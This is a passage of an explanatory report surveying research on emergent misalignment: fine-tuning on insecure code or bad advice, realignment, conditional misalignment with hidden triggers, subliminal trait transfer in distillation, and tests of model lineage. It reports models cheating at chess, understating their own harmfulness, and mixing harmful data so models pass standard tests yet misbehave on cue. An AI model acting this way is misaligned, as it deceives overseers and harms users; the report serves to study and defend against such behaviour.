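In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples is called emergent misalignment.

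*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from that study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the original tests, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. It also mattered that the assistant gave flawed code to people who had not asked for it.

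Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature that stood out was most active, in ordinary text, on the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned fine-tuned models away from it reduced their bad behaviour. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on harmful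 answers strengthens a character who would give such answers and who also behaves badly on other subjects.

If this is right, the harmful training mostly strengthened something the model had already learned. A small amount of good training might then be enough to weaken it.

### Realignment with a few hundred examples

Wang and colleagues tested this on the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code, fine-tuning it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. Afterwards, only 0.1% of the model's answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. This was a single answer, and it was ambiguous.

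Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on good answers about an unrelated subject apparently stopped the bad habit from spreading but removed less of the habit itself. This difference could matter if a court ordered a company to make a model unlearn something.

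Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether the good examples used to realign a model have to match the subject and task of the bad ones. They built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks, such as giving advice and writing summaries. They made models misaligned by training them on bad answers from each dataset, then realigned them with good answers from each. Most pairings of bad and good datasets brought misaligned answers close to zero, whichever subject or task had caused the misalignment.

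The choice of examples still affects how quickly the repair works. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, and fine-tuned it on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Epifano then trained copies of the spoiled model for another 107 steps on 1,712 examples, using a different kind of example for each copy. An AI judge scored the results:

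| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| General chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to new medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | 75 |
| Original model, before the bad advice | about 0.5% | 85.5 |

Further training on general chat halved the rate of misaligned answers, but training on the same number of correct medical answers cut it by more than 90%. Corrected versions of the original bad answers worked no better on this measure than correct answers to new medical questions. A developer repairing such a model may therefore need to know what subject the harmful data covered, but not need the data itself.

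Even the best repair left the medical answers about ten points worse than the original model's. Multiple-choice medical exams did not reveal this damage. Every version Epifano tested scored within one point of the original model on them, while the quality of written answers varied by more than 50 points. The model could still pick the right answer from a list, so training on bad advice had changed how it tended to answer far more than what it knew about medicine.

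### Reasons to distrust a quick recovery

Realignment can look faster than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again, so part of the apparent repair had come from a change in style. This is less of a problem for Epifano's comparison, because the answers in all three sets of further training had similar lengths.

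Smaller models may also recover less fully. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes training three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then on the right answers to the same questions. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the largest model's score rose to 0.80 after the first training and fell to 0.18 after the second. The average for all three sizes fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, while the original models in the study scored 0.07.

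These scores look much worse than those of Wang and Epifano partly because Vaugrante and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only the most harmful reply. This overstates how harmful a model usually is, but it is a sensible way to look for harmful behavior that realignment has missed.

### When the bad behaviour returns

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment remained after later harmless training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chat answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. The researchers then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the format programmers use for text in code. The instruction was harmless but resembled the insecure code used in training. With it, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times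 the rate without it. GPT-4o had given no misaligned answers before the harmful training.

This is called conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. The remaining effect here was tiny. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three separately trained models, or 2,400 in all, so 0.41% is about ten answers, mostly to two of the questions.

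The same team found a far larger effect in a separate experiment that mixed the two kinds of data instead of using one after the other. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o again gave few misaligned answers to the standard questions (less than 0.4%). With the Python instruction, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for the newer GPT-4.1.

The difference probably arises because a model trained on a mixture sees flawed answers to programming requests and good answers to everything else, so it can fit both by learning when to use each. If the harmless answers come last, every example in the final stage pushes the model towards good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and the two experiments also used different proportions of data.

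Topics other than programming can also act as cues. In another test, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The new tests also found misalignment in one of Betley's controls, in which models are trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained this way looked fine on standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions included a similar statement about preparing a class. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect.

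Some cues would be very hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without that instruction, but they nearly always did with it. They also did so fairly often when told never to adopt an unexpected character, presumably because the wording was similar despite the opposite meaning. All these tests used a distinctive answer format from the training data, and the models behaved normally without it.

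The mixed-data result is more worrying for anyone reusing a model built for harm. A developer who mixes harmful examples with a large amount of ordinary chat could produce a model that passes the standard tests but still behaves badly in the situations it was built for.

### Why the larger body of training data pulls harder

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general reason why some training is easy to undo, which they call elasticity. A model disturbed by new training tends to keep the patterns it learned from a larger dataset and lose those it learned from a smaller one.

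The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a good compression program can use that prediction to store the token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. But a model has a limited number of weights and cannot compress everything perfectly, so it saves the most bits overall by doing well on the most common kinds of text in its training data.

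Suppose a model has learned from a large dataset D₁ and a much smaller one, D₂, and a developer adds an even smaller dataset, D₃. Ji and colleagues define

k = size of D₁ ÷ size of D₂

l = size of D₃ ÷ size of D₂

and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. They prove that as D₃ grows, both get worse, at rates related by

dγ₂/dl ≈ k × dγ₁/dl

up to a constant factor. If D₁ is 1,000 times as large as D₂, the model loses its fit to D₂ roughly 1,000 times as fast.

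They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less. The size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring, and the change in how well the model fits that dataset corresponds to the stretch:

size of D₁ × change for D₁ ≈ size of D₂ × change for D₂

The proof depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that the text follows a particular statistical distribution and that the model learns from all three datasets at once. In practice, the order of training can matter a great deal, as the insecure-code experiments suggest.

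To test the idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained Llama models and saved each one at three points during training. They trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, which they call forward alignment, and later versions on answers from earlier ones, which they call inverse alignment. If models resist moving away from their pre-training, inverse alignment should be easier than forward alignment.

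Inverse training, which trains a model back toward an earlier saved version, had a lower training loss than forward training in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of saved versions. For Llama-2-7B trained on a set of general instructions, going from the third version back to the first gave a loss of 0.167, compared with 0.235 for going from the first to the third. But some of the gaps were tiny, the smallest being 0.0002. The loss may also have been lower simply because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

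In a further experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. Models that had received more good examples behaved better at first but declined faster once the bad examples began, and then the decline slowed. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training. The researchers interpret the early drop as a return towards the pre-trained model's behaviour, after which the model has less room to get worse.

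### A thin harmful layer and a harmful foundation

Ji and colleagues' theory suggests a prediction about models built for harm, although they did not study such models. If a model had ordinary pre-training followed by a short harmful fine-tuning stage, realigning it on good examples should weaken the harmful behaviour long before it damages general ability.

If a model has learned from harmful data throughout its training, that data is part of D₁, the good examples used to correct it are the small dataset D₂, and any later fine-tuning is D₃. Training on D₃ should weaken the effect of the good examples much faster than the effect of the harmful data. The model could therefore pass its safety tests after realignment, then become harmful again when a developer adapts it to some harmless task.

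This prediction is an inference from the theory. The first half fits the quick recoveries of GPT-4o and Qwen, but there is much less evidence for the second half. In the closest experiment, Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two acceptable answers, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one misaligned. They raised the share of misaligned answers in pre-training from 32.5% to 100%, aligned the model, and then misaligned it again on one narrow set of data. On the hardest task, the bad behaviour spread to 15% of answers on other subjects instead of 7%. On the easiest task, the pre-training share made almost no difference.

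By contrast, Li and colleagues found that their models were easier to correct when a moderate share of the training data, from the start, was toxic text from 4chan. But at least three quarters of the data was clean, so these models had no harmful foundation in the sense meant here. The researchers also did not check whether the correction survived further fine-tuning.

The prediction for a thin harmful layer is also complicated, because a chat model's good behavior is itself a thin layer on top of pre-training, and harmful fine-tuning may simply remove it. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that this is what happens. Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen programming model: the pre-trained model, the chat model made from it, and that chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code. The comparison measured the probability each version assigned to a reply in which an assistant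 wishes it could kill people who threaten it. The chat model assigned the reply a very low probability. The other two assigned it much higher probabilities, which were very similar to each other.

Later work suggests that the resemblance is only partial. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared pre-trained and misaligned Qwen models on three sets of questions, the largest with 1,414 everyday questions. The models' harmlessness scores usually differed. The correlation between them averaged about 0.3, so one model's scores explain only about 9% of the variation in the other's.

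Wang and colleagues also took a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and fine-tuned it on harmful examples. It became about as misaligned as the normal version did. Loss of earlier alignment may explain part of the bad behaviour in the normal version, but the harmful examples must also cause some of it directly.

If pre-training text contains every sort of character, weakening what the harmful training added will not by itself produce a well-behaved assistant. The examples used for realignment also have to replace whatever good training the harmful data damaged.

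### Harmful traits in harmless outputs

A model distilled from a harmful one may still inherit its traits, even though it doesn't reuse its weights. In the owl experiment, a student model picked up its teacher's preference from number sequences. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning.

Their theory assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Let τ be the teacher's task vector and δ the change to the student's weights when it takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs. Under suitable conditions,

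δ · τ ≥ 0

The student's weights do not move against the teacher's change and will usually move partly in the same direction, whatever the outputs are about. If the two models started from different weights, weights in the same position may have different functions, so the argument no longer holds.

Misalignment can spread from one model to another through answers that look harmless. Askin and colleagues trained a Llama model to be misaligned, had it answer harmless questions, and used another AI model to remove any answers that still looked bad. They then trained a student, which started from the same aligned Llama model as the teacher, on the remaining answers. The student gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, up from 6.7%, compared with 83.3% for the teacher. Students trained on mathematics answers reached only 25.6%, despite having six times as many examples. An aligned teacher brought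 misaligned students back close to their original behaviour.

Abilities can also pass between models through unrelated outputs. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to general questions that did not mention counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers limited which parts of the models they trained. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. In the same study, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game produced lists of numbers, and students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

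A student model can learn a hidden trigger from its teacher. One teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. So a developer who distils a conditionally misaligned model may copy the trigger along with the misalignment.

Transfer is strongest when teacher and student have the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured this with small language models that differed in controlled ways. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

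| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is usually weak. Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a 2026 study of transfer through a million number sequences, a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats led a Qwen student to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

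Distilling into a model from an unrelated family is therefore much safer than using the harmful model's own base, but it does not guarantee safety. Tang and colleagues point to two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

### What to test before reuse

A developer should test a realigned model with prompts that imitate its harmful training data, including the subject, the layout and any standing instructions. If nobody knows what that data was, the developer can try many formats, such as code templates and forum threads, but a clean result will be weaker evidence that the realignment worked.

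The number of answers matters as well. If a model misbehaves at a rate r when given the right cue, the chance of seeing no bad answers in n independent attempts is

(1 − r)ⁿ

At the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues found, a test with 100 answers would miss the problem about 66% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 730 answers, all of which have to include the cue.

An average over many kinds of misbehaviour can hide a serious problem with one of them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a test that scores eight behaviours separately and compares each score with those of the base model and of models fine-tuned on similar harmless data. Some models with a low overall rate of misalignment had changed greatly in one behaviour. A developer should look most closely at the behaviours that would do damage in the planned use.

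Tests of ability should include written answers, since Epifano's multiple-choice exams missed a large fall in quality. Asking a model whether it is harmful is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues had their models rate their own harmfulness. After realignment on trivia, the average self-rating was 0.14, but the models' replies scored 0.43.

A developer with access to the weights can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues mixed small amounts of bad data into GPT-4o's fine-tuning. At only 5% bad data, the toxic-persona feature became more active, while the standard tests still found no misaligned answers. Checking this feature could give an early warning, but a developer would first have to find the corresponding feature in their own model.

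For a distilled model, the best comparison is a control student trained the same way on outputs from the teacher's unmodified base. If the seller will not name the teacher, the developer will need other evidence of where the model came from.

Developers should repeat all these tests after their own fine-tuning. Epifano did not check whether the repaired Qwen model stayed repaired after further training, and elasticity is a reason to expect that some corrections will not last.

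## How can anyone tell which model a set of weights came from?

Several of the methods described so far require knowing which base model a harmful model started from. For example, subtracting a task vector requires the original weights, and a developer who wants to distil a harmful model safely should choose a student with a different base. A model's provenance is the record or evidence of which data, people and earlier models it came from. If the maker did not record the base model, or lied about it, a lineage test can often identify it from the weights or from the model's answers.

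### What developers declare

On Hugging Face, developers can name a model's parent in a "base model" field, but the field is optional and the site does not check what they enter. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), an earlier survey found that more than 60% of the models on the site documented no parent.

Many of these gaps are probably due to carelessness. Kilcher and frzr-labs both named the base models of their 4chan models, although they had more reason than most to expect criticism. But a company may prefer not to say whose work it has built on. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reported that Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, had based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The licence determines whether a company must name the base model, but anyone assessing the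 product for hidden problems needs to know which model it was.

Two older ways of identifying a model help only in special cases. A hash, a short code computed from a file, can identify only an exact copy, because changing a single weight produces a completely different code. A watermark is a hidden mark that the maker trains into a model before release, and people who build models for harm have little reason to add one.

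### Why related weights stay alike

Developers start pre-training from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same architecture and similar abilities. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so the fine-tuned model's weight vector, Φ₀ + ΔΦ, still points in almost the same direction as the original model's, Φ₀.

The cosine between two models' weights measures whether one came from the other. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a compressed copy of the open-weight model Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 when they compared it with an unrelated model of the same shape.

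Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads about 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights instead of 15 gigabytes, and compares this sample with stored samples from 37 base models. It combines cosine similarity with three other measures to calculate a probability, and reports a match only at 90% or above. In tests, it identified the right parent for all 13 models whose developers had documented one, and reported no match for any of 107 unrelated pairs. These results are good, but the test was small. If the true rate of false matches were 2.8%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 107 independent tries.

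A similarity score means little without knowing how unrelated models score. In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how much the weights varied within each layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. Huawei denied the accusation. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

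Even an unusually high score may have another explanation. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models. Some pairs had the same base, some came from the same series but had different sizes, and some had nothing in common. For each table of weights W, they calculated its overall size:

t(W) = √(sum of the squares of all the weights in W)

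They listed these sizes from the first layer to the last and correlated the two models' lists, stretching the shorter list if one model had fewer layers. As expected, pairs with the same base scored highest. But pairs from the same series also scored higher than independent pairs, although neither model descended from the other. The developer's training recipe apparently leaves its own pattern, so a moderately high score may show that two models share a developer rather than a base.

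### Removing what all trained models share

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tried to isolate the part of a model's weights that only its relatives would share. Modern language models consist of blocks, and each block adds a correction to the data passing through it:

x_new = x + F(x)

Inside F, one table of weights, W_in, transforms the data, and another, W_out, turns the result back into the original form. Multiplying the two gives a square table, M = W_out W_in, with d rows and d columns. Thakur and Khoury split M into two parts:

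M = (tr(M) / d) × I + E

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and I is a table with ones on that diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M has the rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), then tr(M) is 8 and the diagonal average is 4. Subtracting 4 from each diagonal number leaves E, with the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1).

The first part grows in any network of this kind during training, related or not. When the researchers used only its strength to look for relatives, they did worse than guessing. They therefore discard it and compare what remains, block by block:

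score(A, B) = average over all blocks of the cosine between E in model A and E in model B

A model compared with itself scores 1, and independently trained models score close to 0.

Thakur and Khoury tested this on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of small language models. The related models included fine-tuned and compressed models, and models with up to 70% of their weights deleted (85% in a further test on the small networks). In both sets, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Among the language models, the lowest score for a related pair was 0.855 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.004.

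Plain cosine similarity also separated both sets perfectly, so these tests do not show that the new method is needed for ordinary copies. But when the researchers disguised copies in ways that left the models' outputs unchanged, the new score stayed the same, while plain comparisons lost most of their signal or failed.

They also compared Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with ten public models of the same architecture:

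| Model | Relationship to Llama 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Fine-tuned for conversation | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Fine-tuned for conversation | 0.995 |
| Code Llama | Trained much further on code | 0.336 |
| Seven others | Trained independently | −0.00005 to 0.0004 |

Thakur and Khoury write that all seven independent models had scores below 0.00005 in absolute value, but their results list 0.0004 for one of them, OpenLLaMA-7B. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, because even Code Llama scored hundreds of times higher.

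To decide whether a suspect is related, they check whether it scores higher than every one of n independent models. If the suspect were simply another independent model, the chance of this would be at most

1 / (n + 1)

With seven models, the risk of error is 1 in 8, or 12.5%. To reduce it to 5%, a tester would need 19 independent models with the same architecture, and many architectures have fewer. In practice, the huge gap between the scores is more persuasive than the formal error rate.

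The method works only if the two models have the same number of layers and the same width. It also gives the same score whichever model came first, so the tester needs release dates or other records to determine the order.

### Working out what went into a merged model

Developers often merge models by averaging their weights, and a merged model has more than one parent. A tester who has the likely parents can work out how much each contributed.

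Suppose two parents have only three weights each, A = (2, 0, 1) and B = (0, 4, 1), and the merged model has the weights (1.5, 1, 1). If A's share is s, then B's is 1 − s, and

(1.5, 1, 1) = s × (2, 0, 1) + (1 − s) × (0, 4, 1)

The first weight gives 2s = 1.5, so s = 0.75. The second gives 4(1 − s) = 1, so s is again 0.75. The model is therefore 75% A and 25% B. The third weight can't be used to find s, because it is 1 in both parents and would be 1 in any mixture of them.

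Real models never fit so exactly, so modelDNA looks for the shares that leave the smallest total error over about half a million sampled weights of each type. The parents usually share a base, which makes them almost identical and the shares hard to calculate. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the shares to add up to 1. They can then subtract one parent from everything and work with the differences:

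child − B = s × (A − B)

In the example this is (1.5, −3, 0) = s × (2, −4, 0), and s is again 0.75.

The method was tested on merged models whose makers had published the proportions they used. One maker had combined three models in the proportions 36%, 34% and 30%, and the method estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. Another had blended two models in proportions that changed from layer to layer, and the estimates for one type of weight matched the published values almost perfectly.

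The tool uses a stricter test to decide whether a model is a merge at all. Adding a second parent to the calculation always improves the fit a little, even for a model that has only one. The tool therefore requires the mixture to remove at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. The three-way merge reached only 22%, so the tool labelled it ambiguous even though it had estimated the shares correctly.

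The tool can only choose among the candidate parents it is given. In one test, Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, and the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent. When they included the true parent and two wrong candidates, it assigned 100% to the true parent.

The same subtraction could help trace models built for harm, most of which share a base with many harmless models. A plain comparison would match GPT-4chan with every other model fine-tuned from GPT-J, so it could not show that a suspect came from GPT-4chan. But a tester could subtract GPT-J's weights from GPT-4chan and the suspect, then compare the resulting task vectors. Separate training runs usually produce task vectors that point in very different directions, so a close match would suggest that the suspect inherited GPT-4chan's training. The match would not be conclusive, because two parents of the three-way merge had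 task vectors with a correlation of 0.987, which can happen when developers fine-tune on overlapping data or start from the same fine-tuned model.

### Tests that only need the model's answers

Companies often offer a model through an online service and keep the weights private. A tester can then only send prompts and study the replies. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short random prompts to the suspect and to a possible parent, and count how often both produce the same next token:

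μ = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

Unrelated models sometimes agree, so the researchers also measure how often the suspect agrees with a set of unrelated control models. They report a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

Suppose the tester sends 1,000 prompts. The suspect agrees with the possible parent on 400 of them and with the closest control on 300. A standard test divides the difference by the amount of variation one would expect from chance:

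z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 4.7

If the true rates of agreement were equal, a difference this large would occur less than once in 500,000 tests. If the suspect had agreed with the possible parent on only 330 prompts, z would be about 1.4 and the chance about 7%, above the usual limit of 5%.

More controls create more chances of a fluke, so the researchers set stricter limits. For m controls, the strongest result must have a probability below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the weakest. This keeps the overall risk of a false match by chance at 5% or less.

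That 5% covers only chance in the choice of prompts. Two medical models trained separately may agree with each other more than either agrees with a general model, and more prompts will only strengthen the evidence that they are similar. Nikolić and colleagues saw this in tests on more than 600 models, where using more prompts found more of the true relatives but also increased the share of matches that were false. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true ones.

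The choice of controls matters even more. When the researchers used only four controls chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct. Someone testing a model trained on forum posts should therefore include unrelated models trained on similar posts among the controls, if any exist.

Differences in prompt format can also spoil the comparison. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) repeated the test of Nikolić and colleagues on 770 pairs of models, sending each model prompts in the format its developer recommends, which was plain text for base models and text laid out as a conversation for chat models. The test did only slightly better than guessing, but it separated related models from unrelated ones very well when every model received plain text.

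Stemma avoids much of this problem by asking multiple-choice questions. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out who copied from whom by looking for shared variants. In the same way, Stemma looks for questions on which the original model makes an unusual mistake. From 3,000 general-knowledge questions, it selects 40 that meet these conditions:

- The original model chooses a wrong answer.
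- It makes the same choice whatever order the options are in.
- It clearly prefers that answer to the others.
- An unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake.

The tester then asks the suspect model each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counts how many of the 160 answers match. In one illustration, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same preferred answer as Qwen2.5-7B on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

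With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs counted as matches, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs. It found 93.5% in a second test in which Zhang and colleagues varied the suspect models' instructions and settings.

A test with a false positive rate of 1% can still wrongly flag many models. Suppose someone uses such a test to search 10,000 models for descendants of a harmful model, and 100 of them are descendants. The test would find about 88 of those, but it would also flag 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 models. More than half of the flagged models would not be descendants. A test like this is better for choosing which models to investigate than for deciding where they came from.

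Similar answers may also come from similar training data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and listed each model's 20 most likely next tokens. For each prompt, they divided the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on at least one. They then subtracted the overlap between answers to different prompts, which comes from words that are common everywhere.

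| Relationship | Overlap | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that had learned from the same data but shared no weights resembled each other slightly more than parents and children did. The first two rows contain only three pairs each, but models that other organisations had trained on the same data also scored high. Models that two people trained separately on the /pol/ dataset might therefore look related in a test like this.

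The main version of TokenPrint reads a model's internal activity near the last layer, so it needs the weights. A version that used only the final token probabilities worked slightly better. Wu and colleagues also used the method to search 33 candidates for the base of each of five models. The right base was always in the top two but came first only once. The method is therefore useful for making a shortlist, which a tester can check against the weights if they are available.

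### When the model has a new task

A text generator converted into an abuse detector may only answer "abusive" or "harmless", so a tester cannot compare its next tokens with another model's or ask it multiple-choice questions. If the weights are available, the tester can still compare the layers that the developer kept. If the weights are unavailable, the test must rely on a trait of the original model that remains after the change of task.

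*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for image models. These models usually have a backbone, which extracts information from a picture, and a smaller head, which turns that information into the required output. *UniReFP* assumes that a thief copies a model, keeps the backbone, attaches a new head, fine-tunes the result for a different task and offers it as an online service. The original owner can only send pictures to the service and see the results.

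To prepare the test, the owner adds a head that identifies the kinds of object in a picture to the original backbone. The owner then takes 100 pictures from the training data, divides them into groups of ten, and makes small changes to the pixels. The changes push the owner's model towards identifying the same objects in all ten pictures in a group, even though the pictures show different things. They also push independently trained models towards giving different answers for those pictures.

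A model with the stolen backbone should make many of the same mistakes as the owner's model, whatever its head produces. Whether it draws boxes around objects or colours in the area each one covers, the owner can turn the output into a list of objects. If the lists within each group are unusually alike, the suspect model probably came from the owner's.

The researchers tested every change between three tasks (naming, locating and outlining objects) on three sets of pictures, making 18 cases. In each case they compared 50 repurposed models with 50 independent ones and measured how often a random repurposed model scored higher than a random independent one. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was above 0.8 in all 18 cases and at least 0.97 in 13. An older method that they adapted for comparison achieved between 0.77 and 0.95 in the cases it could handle.

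When Geng and colleagues also changed the copied models in other ways, some results fell to about 0.74. The method was weakest against distillation. It scored below 0.7 in seven of nine tests on distilled models with no change of task, and several of those scores were close to chance.

These figures show how well the method ranks models, but not how many independent models it would wrongly identify as derived from another at a given threshold. Geng and colleagues also tested only image models, and their new tasks used the same kinds of object as the old ones. Retraining a language model that wrote abuse to detect it is a much larger change of task.

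### What ancestry leaves open

Distillation is a problem for nearly every lineage test, because a student trained from its own starting weights inherits none of the teacher's. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled language models scored about 0.002, as low as models with no connection to the teacher. A low score is correct for a test of inherited weights, but the student may still have learned harmful behaviour from the teacher, sometimes through subliminal learning.

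A model can get its weights from one model and much of its later behaviour from another. Wu and colleagues tried to trace five such models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own model, R1. A weight comparison would link the five to Qwen and Llama but miss their connection to R1.

Claims about distillation are therefore hard to settle from outside. In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model through distillation, and researchers replied that there was no evidence for it (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A company that runs the teacher model may have records of who requested its outputs, which an outsider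 with only the student's weights lacks.

Failing to find a model's parent is much weaker evidence than finding one. Most of the tests assume that the person who adapted the model did not try to defeat them. Someone who wants to hide its origin may succeed, because further training or deliberate changes can weaken the evidence. The true parent may also be missing from the tester's collection, which is likely if criminals built it and never published it.

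A confirmed match can help to enforce an order to delete a model and everything derived from it, but it does not show why anyone trained the model or what data they used. For example, a lineage test on HateBERT would show only that it descends from BERT.

A lineage score also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is now. Llama 2 Chat scored 0.995 against the base model, although Meta had trained it to behave quite differently. So a model descended from GPT-4chan may have become harmless, and a model with a harmless base may have recently been trained to write abuse.

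## What do laws, licences and hosting sites forbid?

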